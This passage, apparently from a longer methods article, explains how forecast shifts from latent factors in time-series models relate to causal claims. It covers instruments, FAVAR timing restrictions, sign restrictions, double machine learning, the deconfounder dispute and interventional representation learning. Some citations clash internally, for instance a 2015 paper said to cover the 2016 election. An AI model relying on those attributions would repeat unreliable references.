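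$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum_h \hat\Delta_h\,\Delta_h}{\sum_h \Delta_h^2}, \qquad \text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_h (\hat\Delta_h - \Delta_h)^2}{\sum_h \Delta_h^2}}$$

A perfect match has a gain of 1 and an error of 0. Suppose the model is exactly right but the researcher clamps $f_2$. The shifts are then 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02, which gives a gain of 0.79 and an error of 0.22. The model looks damped only because the clamp blocked a response that occurs in the true system.

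The comparison should use average outcomes, because a forecast is naturally smoother than a real series. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) changed the persistence of simulated series, then estimated persistence from the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The estimates were high even for series with little persistence, and the researchers conclude that both models overestimate persistence. Part of this apparent overestimate could arise because a forecast that settles near the average is smooth regardless of the series.

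Researchers should choose the factor before they look at the true response. For each input, Yang and colleagues calculated the edit to the hidden state that would produce the correct shift. These edits worked almost perfectly, with a typical gain of 1.00, but their directions were almost unrelated to those of the changes that the matched histories actually caused in the state (median cosine 0.028). In most cases, edits aimed at shuffled, incorrect targets fitted into a set of directions just as small as the one for correct targets. Finding an edit that gives the right answer therefore shows that the state is editable, but doesn't show that the model has a factor with that effect. Yang and colleagues also predicted an edit from each unaltered state and compared it with a single fixed direction scaled to the same length as the ideal edit. The predicted edits had a typical gain of 0.58, compared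 with 0.23 for the fixed direction, so a fixed direction is a useful control.

To test for confounding, the researcher needs two versions of the simulated system, one observational and one randomised. A model like Chronos-2 infers relationships from the history it receives, so the researcher can push the same factor after a history from each version. For a forecaster trained on a single system, the researcher has to train two copies, one on each version, and match the factor between them. In the first confidence world, the copy trained on ordinary data gives the forecast shift of 1.6 worked out earlier. The copy trained on data with randomised confidence gives 0, so the whole shift of 1.6 is due to confounding.

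When a factor passes this check, the result applies only to systems like the simulated ones. Extending the check to real records requires stretches with and without confounding, which many datasets lack. Bai tried this on electricity-transformer records from the collection that the Chronos and PatchTST ablations also used. Least squares gave an effect of −0.25 and Chronos-2 gave +0.08, but confounding varied too little across the 59 windows to tell whether either was right.

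## Getting from factor evidence to a causal claim

A forecast shift can suggest which real effect to look for. Estimating that effect requires something the forecasting model does not contain, either a change in the world whose cause the researcher knows or an assumption that can take its place. Several methods that use one of these also include latent factors, but mostly to control for other influences.

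### Naming the action, the outcome and the time span

The claim "raising the confidence factor raises forecast spending" doesn't describe an action anyone could take. A testable version would be "a four-week advertising campaign raises average card spending per household over the next three months, compared with no campaign."

The measured effect can depend on the time span of the study. If the campaign leads people to buy in the first month what they would otherwise have bought in the second, the study will show an effect over one month but not over three.

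Another useful check is whether the action moves the factor at all. One can run records from places with and without a past campaign through the model's encoder and compare the factor's values. If the values are the same, the forecast shift is not evidence about the effects of such campaigns. If the factor is 0.5 higher after a campaign, the relevant perturbation is 0.5, not one unit.

### Experiments and instruments

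Suppose a researcher chooses at random which households see the campaign. The choice is then unrelated to income and to every other cause of spending, recorded or not, so the difference in average spending between the two groups estimates the campaign's effect. To get the effect of confidence itself, one divides by how far the campaign raised confidence:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z, c)}$$

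Here $z$ is 1 for households that saw the campaign and 0 for the rest, $c$ is confidence, and $y$ is spending. To see why this works, we can write spending as $y = \beta c + k$, where $k$ is everything else that affects it. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(z,y) = \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,c) + \mathrm{Cov}(z,k)$, and the last term is zero if the campaign affects spending only through confidence. A variable like $z$ is called an instrument.

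The two confidence worlds in the earlier example had the same forecaster and the same forecast shift of 1.6, but an instrument can distinguish them. Suppose the campaign raises confidence by 0.5. If income drives both confidence and spending, spending does not change and the effect is $0/0.5 = 0$. If confidence drives spending, spending rises by 1 and the effect is $1/0.5 = 2$. The survey error that lowered the forecaster's figure from 2 to 1.6 does not bias these estimates, because it is the same on average in both groups.

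The method fails if the campaign also affects spending in another way. Suppose the advertisement comes with coupons that raise spending by 0.3 on their own. If the true effect is zero, the formula gives $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, and the mistake can't be detected from the calculation alone. Sending some households the coupons without the advertisement would reveal it, because their spending would still rise.

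An instrument that barely moves confidence also fails, because it makes the estimate too imprecise. If spending has a standard deviation of 2 and each group contains 500 households, the difference in average spending has a standard error of about 0.126. Dividing by 0.5, the campaign's effect on confidence, gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the effect of confidence on spending, which is small enough to be useful. If the campaign raised confidence by only 0.05, the standard error would be about 2.5, which is too large to be useful.

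The estimation method also has to use an instrument as an instrument rather than as another model input. In the simulated tissue market described earlier, adding raw instruments to the inputs of forecasting models improved their forecasts but made their estimates of price effects worse.

### Factors as controls for a policy surprise

Nobody randomises interest rates, so economists look for changes in policy that nothing else in the economy explains. Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz (2005), in *Measuring the Effects of Monetary Policy*, used latent factors for this in a model called a factor-augmented vector autoregression (FAVAR):

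$$\begin{pmatrix} F_t \\ R_t \end{pmatrix} = \Phi(L) \begin{pmatrix} F_{t-1} \\ R_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + v_t, \qquad X_t = \Lambda_f F_t + \Lambda_r R_t + e_t$$

$R_t$ is the federal funds rate, the US central bank's main policy instrument. $X_t$ contains 120 monthly series from 1959 to 2001, and $F_t$ contains a few factors that summarise them. $\Phi(L)$ contains the coefficients on past values, and $v_t$ contains the innovations.

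To reach a causal claim, Bernanke and colleagues assume that the factors do not respond to a surprise in the interest rate within the same month. If so, any connection between the factors' innovations and the rate's innovation must come from the central bank responding to the economy. The policy shock is the part of the rate's innovation that the factors' innovations do not predict, and the model traces its effects through all 120 series. The assumption still allows individual fast-moving series, such as share prices, to respond immediately.

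The factors serve only to represent what the central bank knew. A small model with only industrial production, consumer prices and the interest rate implied that prices rise after a rate increase. The usual explanation of this "price puzzle" is that the bank raises rates when it expects inflation, and a model without the bank's information wrongly treats that response as a surprise. Adding one factor reduced the puzzle considerably, although prices still rose slightly in the first year.

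This design also avoids the rotation problem. Regressing the interest rate on $f_1$ and $f_2$ leaves the same residual as regressing it on the rotated factors $g_1$ and $g_2$, since each pair can be computed from the other. Bernanke and colleagues point out that they need to recover only the space that the factors span. This is enough because they perturb a measured interest rate. To estimate the effect of a shock to the "real activity" factor, a researcher would first have to identify that factor, for example by letting only production, employment and consumption series depend on it.

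The grouped sparse autoencoder model of 2025 replaces the linear encoder with a neural one. A better encoder may capture more of what the bank knew, so that less of the bank's response to news is mistaken for a surprise. But the claim that the economy takes a month to react comes from the restriction, and even very accurate forecasts from the network are not evidence for it.

The restriction can be wrong without any obvious sign. Let $x$ be the innovation in activity and $r$ the innovation in the rate:

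$$r = 0.5x + s, \qquad x = -0.5s + e$$

The policy shock $s$ lowers activity within the month, and $s$ and the activity shock $e$ are independent with variance 1. Regressing $r$ on $x$ gives a coefficient of 0.1 instead of the true 0.5. The residual, which is taken to be the policy shock, is $0.8s + 0.4e$, so a fifth of its variance comes from $e$. The method also sets the policy shock's same-month effect on activity to zero, when the true effect is −0.5.

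### Sign restrictions and shocks in disguise

Some economists replace the timing assumption with a weaker one about the directions in which variables move. *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks* (Wolf, 2018) examines a scheme in which any shock that raises the interest rate and lowers inflation counts as a candidate policy tightening. A mixture of other shocks can also meet both conditions, even though no other single shock does so in standard models.

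Wolf's simplest model has three equations. If the central bank raises the rate by 2 for each unit of inflation and by 1 for each unit of output, and inflation rises by 1 with each unit of output, unit shocks have these effects:

| Shock | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy tightening | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Higher demand | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Higher supply | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
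| Higher demand and supply together | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The first and last rows have the same signs for inflation and the interest rate. A researcher who relied on those two signs could conclude that tighter policy raises output. Wolf argues that this happened in a well-known study whose sign restrictions suggested that monetary tightening, if anything, boosts output.

Sign restrictions therefore leave a set of answers, and more data do not shrink it to one. Even with an infinite sample, a Bayesian analysis weights the answers within the set by the prior alone, according to *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026). The most popular prior favours the most volatile shocks, but Wolf (2022) notes in *What Can We Learn from Sign-Restricted VARs?* that a shock's volatility has nothing to do with its effects. It is better to report the whole set. Restricting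 the bank's own behaviour also helps. The disguised mixtures imply that the bank cuts rates when output rises, so requiring the opposite removes many of them.

### External instruments and local projections

An external instrument is a series from outside the model that moves with the policy shock and with no other shock. A common choice is the change in interest-rate markets in a short window around a central bank announcement. *Robust Impulse Responses using External Instruments* (2023) states the assumption that only monetary policy causes unexpected rate changes in that window, and combines such instruments with a dynamic factor model. The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that the instrument can be a noisy or partial measure of the shock, as long as it is relevant and exogenous.

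Exogenous instruments are hard to find. In *Beyond Validity*, Huang and Neri (2026) ran the same seven-variable model of the US economy with eight widely used instruments for monetary policy. Valid and sufficiently informative instruments should all give the same responses in large samples, but the estimates differed substantially in size and shape. Two influential instruments implied policy shocks of opposite sign in 43.75 percent of months between 1979 and 2019. Most of the instruments were also correlated with measures of government spending news, which exogenous instruments should not be.

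Contamination of this kind can produce plausible results. Suppose an instrument has a covariance of 0.8 with the policy shock and 0.2 with the demand shock in the table above. The estimate is then a blend of the two rows, and a one-unit rise in the interest rate appears to lower output by 0.43. The sign is right, but the true fall is 1. Huang and Neri also found large biases with sensible signs in simulations. They propose stating how much contamination one is willing to tolerate, computing the range of responses compatible with it, and reporting the point at which the conclusion no longer holds.

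Once a researcher has a shock or an instrument for one, a local projection measures its effects over time. It is a separate regression for each horizon $h$:

$$y_{t+h} = \mu_h + \theta_h x_t + \text{controls} + \xi_{h,t}$$

The coefficients $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ are the responses to $x_t$ at successive horizons. In the two-factor example, if someone could record the innovation $u_1$, the regression estimates would converge to 2, 1.9, 1.67 and 1.41, without a neural network. With an instrument $z_t$ for $x_t$, the response at horizon $h$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(z_t, y_{t+h})/\mathrm{Cov}(z_t, x_t)$.

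A vector autoregression instead fits short-run dynamics and extrapolates. A rule that captured only the first step of that response, a 5% fall from 2 to 1.9, and repeated it would give 1.81 and 1.71 for the next two values. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods estimate the same thing in large samples if the autoregression includes enough past values. With short records, local projections have less bias and more variance than vector autoregressions, and the paper recommends local projections because their confidence intervals are more reliable. The choice of method does not determine whether the estimate is causal, because if $x_t$ is contaminated, both methods estimate the response to the contaminated shock.

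### Adjusting for measured causes

Without a shock or an instrument, a researcher has to adjust for the common causes of $c$ and $y$. Double machine learning does this with two forecasting models. One predicts confidence from the recorded causes $W$ and the other predicts spending from them. The effect is the slope between the two sets of errors:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y - \hat y(W),\ c - \hat c(W))}{\mathrm{Var}(c - \hat c(W))}$$

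Using two models helps because the bias in the estimated effect depends on the product of their mistakes, which is small when both mistakes are small. Suppose income $u$ drives both confidence and the outcome, with $c = u + e$ and $y = 2u$, and both models are slightly off, with $\hat c = 0.9u$ and $\hat y = 1.9u$. The errors are $0.1u + e$ and $0.1u$. Their covariance is 0.01, so the estimated effect is $0.01/0.26$, or about 0.04, while the true effect is zero. If the researcher had removed income only from confidence, the estimate would have been $0.2/0.26 = 0.77$. Each model has to make its predictions on data it was not trained on, or overfitting distorts the errors. With time series, this means leaving a gap between the training and prediction periods, since neighbouring months resemble each other.

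A network that predicts confidence and spending well from their common causes makes the adjustment more accurate. But the method assumes that $W$ contains all of those causes. If $W$ omits income, a more flexible network cannot correct for the omission.

Noisy records of a missing cause can sometimes be enough. In the earlier example, a forecaster with tax data that measured income imperfectly still shifted its forecast by 0.89 per unit of confidence. Suppose the researcher finds a second record of income, such as bank data, whose errors are unrelated to those in the tax data and to everything else. Let $\beta$ be the effect of confidence and $\gamma$ the effect of income. The covariances of spending with confidence and with the second record give two equations:

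$$1.25\beta + \gamma = 2, \qquad \beta + \gamma = 2$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $\beta = 0$, the right answer. This method assumes that the two records' errors are unrelated. If both records miss the same undeclared earnings, that assumption fails and the answer is wrong. A third record would provide a check, because every pair should give the same $\beta$.

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a missing cause would have to be to overturn a result. In a linear model, omitting a cause adds $\gamma\delta$ to the estimate, where $\gamma$ is the cause's effect on spending and $\delta$ is how much higher the cause tends to be when confidence is one unit higher, given the controls. Leaving out income added $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. If the estimate after adjustment is 0.5, a missing cause with less than a third of income's $\gamma\delta$ could account for the whole result. An honest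 report would include that comparison.

### The dispute over learned stand-ins for missing causes

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposes using a learned factor in place of unmeasured confounders when there are many possible causes at once. Its example is the effect of each actor on a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because action films hire certain actors and also earn more. The method, called the deconfounder, fits a factor model to the casts, infers a factor for each film, and adjusts for that factor as if it were genre.

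Part of this can be tested. Once the factor is known, the presence of one actor should not help predict the presence of another, and *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) lists this check among the method's appeals. But the assumption that no missing confounder affects only a single actor cannot be tested.

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that a correct factor model is not enough. A small example in the same spirit has three causes that share a hidden factor, $A_j = U + e_j$, where $U$ and each $e_j$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Consider two worlds:

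$$\text{1:}\quad Y = A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{2:}\quad Y = 4U + \varepsilon'$$

with noise variances of 5 and 1. In both worlds the outcome has variance 17 and a covariance of 4 with each cause, so the data are identical. Yet each cause has an effect of 1 in the first world and none in the second.

The inferred factor does not help, because it is computed from the causes. Here, $\hat Z = (A_1 + A_2 + A_3)/4$. The best forecast of $Y$ is $A_1 + A_2 + A_3$, which equals $4\hat Z$, so a regression can put the weight on the causes or on the factor and fit equally well.

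D'Amour also proved more generally that even when the data completely determine the factor model, they do not determine the causal effects unless there is no confounding or one restricts how the outcome may depend on the factor and the causes. In an experiment with 15,000 data points, a weak penalty of a kind routinely used in training could push the estimate to almost any value compatible with the data. Anyone who fits such a model with a neural network may therefore get an estimate determined by the training settings.

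Adding causes reduces the error in each cause's estimated effect but increases the error for raising them all together. With $m$ causes in the second world, an ordinary regression overstates each cause's effect by $4/(m+1)$, which is 1 for three causes and 0.04 for 99, but the error for raising all 99 together is still 3.96. As the number of causes grows, $U$ can be inferred from them more exactly. In the limit, a combination of causes typical of a high $U$ never occurs with a low $U$, so the data can't be used to separate the causes' effects from that of $U$.

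Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) concluded in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* that, under the assumptions that justify the deconfounder, plain regression on the causes also becomes correct as the number of causes grows, so the factor model adds nothing. They repeated every deconfounder analysis with available data and found no consistent advantage over plain regression. In the film data, both methods estimated that the comics writer Stan Lee's cameos, about 200 seconds in total, contributed \$15.5 billion of revenue. Adjusting for each film's budget gave far more reasonable results.

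In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) had already replied to another group of critics. They argued that the critics' counterexamples broke the method's assumptions, chiefly the assumption that the causes determine the factor exactly. The reply is fair for those counterexamples, but the small example above breaks the same assumption, and so will most real datasets with a modest number of causes. Wang and Blei also describe the method as "not a turnkey solution" and say that it does not excuse researchers from trying to measure confounders.

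Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. In *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate only effects outside the direction that the hidden factor drives. In the example, raising $A_1$ by one while lowering $A_2$ by one has no effect in either world, so that effect can be determined from the data. They also warn that a flexible factor model may copy a single cause, and they use priors that discourage this. In an Alzheimer's dataset, their factors recovered much of the adjustment obtained from spinal-fluid measurements. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) proves a new identification result for a hidden confounder that takes only finitely many values. Given D'Amour's theorem, such a result must also restrict the outcome or the kind of effect in question. Versions exist for time series and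 spatial data, but *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) notes that they generally lack guarantees that hold without a specific model.

A forecaster's latent factor is a weaker basis for causal adjustment than the deconfounder's. Like the deconfounder's, it is a function of the inputs, so it adds no information to a regression that already includes them. Training also selects it for predicting the outcome, so it may contain consequences of the cause under study, such as the web traffic that a price cut brings in. Adjusting for those would remove part of the effect.

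### Predicting the path without the action

Factors are on firmer ground when some places experience an action and others do not. Suppose one region runs the confidence campaign and 19 others do not. Before the campaign, spending in each region $i$ follows

$$y_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $f_t$ is a common factor, such as the national business cycle, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the region responds to it. The 19 other regions reveal $f_t$ during the campaign, and earlier data reveal $\lambda_i$ for the campaign region. If $\lambda_i$ is 1.5 and the factor stands at 2, spending without the campaign should have been 3. If it was 3.4, the estimated effect is 0.4.

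With several factors, the choice of rotation again does not matter, because every rotation gives the same prediction of the missing path. The method assumes that the region would have kept its old relationship to the factors and that nothing else happened there at the same time. If a factory closed in the same month, the method would attribute the effect of the closure to the campaign. If the campaign was run in that region because spending there was already about to recover, the method would attribute the recovery to the campaign too.

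Two checks can expose such problems. One is to rerun the analysis as if the campaign had begun a year earlier. The estimated effect before the real start date should be near zero. The other is to treat each of the 19 remaining regions in turn as if it had run the campaign. If several of them show effects as large as 0.4, the real estimate is not remarkable. Even if none does, the p-value cannot be lower than $1/20$ with 20 regions.

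### Learning factors from interventions

All of these methods use the latent factors only as aids to causal inference. Causal representation learning aims to learn factors that are themselves the causes, usually by training on data from interventions on the system.

The two-factor example shows why interventions help. Suppose an experimenter raises $u_1$ by one in some weeks and $u_2$ by one in others. In the $f$ version of the model, each intervention changes one innovation. In the rotated version, raising $u_1$ changes $v_1$ by 0.89 and $v_2$ by −0.45, and in the diagonal version it also changes both innovations. A learner who knows that each intervention changes a single mechanism can therefore reject both alternatives. Without interventions, the learner could never do so using data from a Gaussian version of the model.

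This depends on knowing that each intervention has only one target. If the experimenter's first action also raises $u_2$ by 0.5, the learner will build that mixture into the first factor. If the true innovations are independent with equal variance, the recovered innovations will then have a correlation of −0.45 in ordinary weeks instead of zero, which is a warning sign.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested methods representing the main approaches to causal representation learning. They built an optical experiment that satisfied the field's core assumptions and whose true factors, the inputs to the apparatus, were known. None of the methods recovered the factors. Most also failed on a simplified simulation of the experiment, so messy real measurements cannot fully explain the failures. In economic or weather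 data, the true factors are unknown and interventions rarely have a single target, so a factor learned by one of these methods is still a hypothesis.

### From a forecast shift to a test

Suppose that perturbing the confidence factor shifts a spending forecast by 1.6 per unit, and that the shift passes the checks on the factor, the perturbation and the controls. The hypothesis is that making people more confident without changing their incomes would make them spend more.

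Before looking at any outcome data, the researcher writes down the action, the outcome, the time span, the predicted size and the result that would count against the hypothesis. For a campaign that raises confidence by 0.5, the model's figure implies that spending will rise by 0.8. The predicted rise is zero if income explains everything. Fixing these choices in advance prevents the researcher from trying several outcomes and time spans and reporting the one that agrees with the model.

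US presidential elections may already provide a natural experiment, because they abruptly change how people feel about the economy according to their party. When the president's party loses, optimism about government economic policy falls sharply in counties that lean towards that party, relative to other counties. *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, by Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou, uses a county's ideology combined with the timing of elections as an instrument for this optimism. Its estimate of the effect on consumer spending is precise, very small, and indistinguishable from zero. *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2015), an updated version that includes the 2016 election, also finds large shifts in expectations and no effect on actual spending.

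The most obvious flaw in the instrument is that a new government might favour its own supporters through taxes or contracts. This would raise spending in the same counties where optimism rose and make the estimate too large, so it would not easily explain an estimate near zero. If optimism did raise spending, some other influence would have had to cancel the effect.

Researchers disagree about the effect on spending. *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption* finds that a single "sentiment" factor, much like the one in this example, describes household beliefs well, and that optimists and pessimists switch positions when the party in the White House changes. But it also argues that political affiliation plays a central role in consumption. The election evidence also concerns opinions about government policy. People may change their minds about the national economy without expecting their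 own pay to change, and a campaign that made them feel more secure in their jobs could have a different effect.

A randomised trial could test the causal claim for one particular campaign. With 500 households in each group and the earlier standard error of 0.13, a rise of 0.8 in spending would be about six standard errors from zero. If the measured rise were 0.05 instead, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.30 and exclude the model's figure. The factor would still shift the forecast by 1.6 per unit, but that number would not be a sound basis for planning the campaign.

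If spending rose by 0.8, the campaign would have worked, though not necessarily through confidence, since advertising can also remind people of things they want to buy. The trial would also be too small to distinguish a rise of 0.8 from the rise of 1 expected if confidence drove spending and the survey measured confidence with error. The two differ by only about one and a half standard errors, and halving the standard error would take four times as many households.
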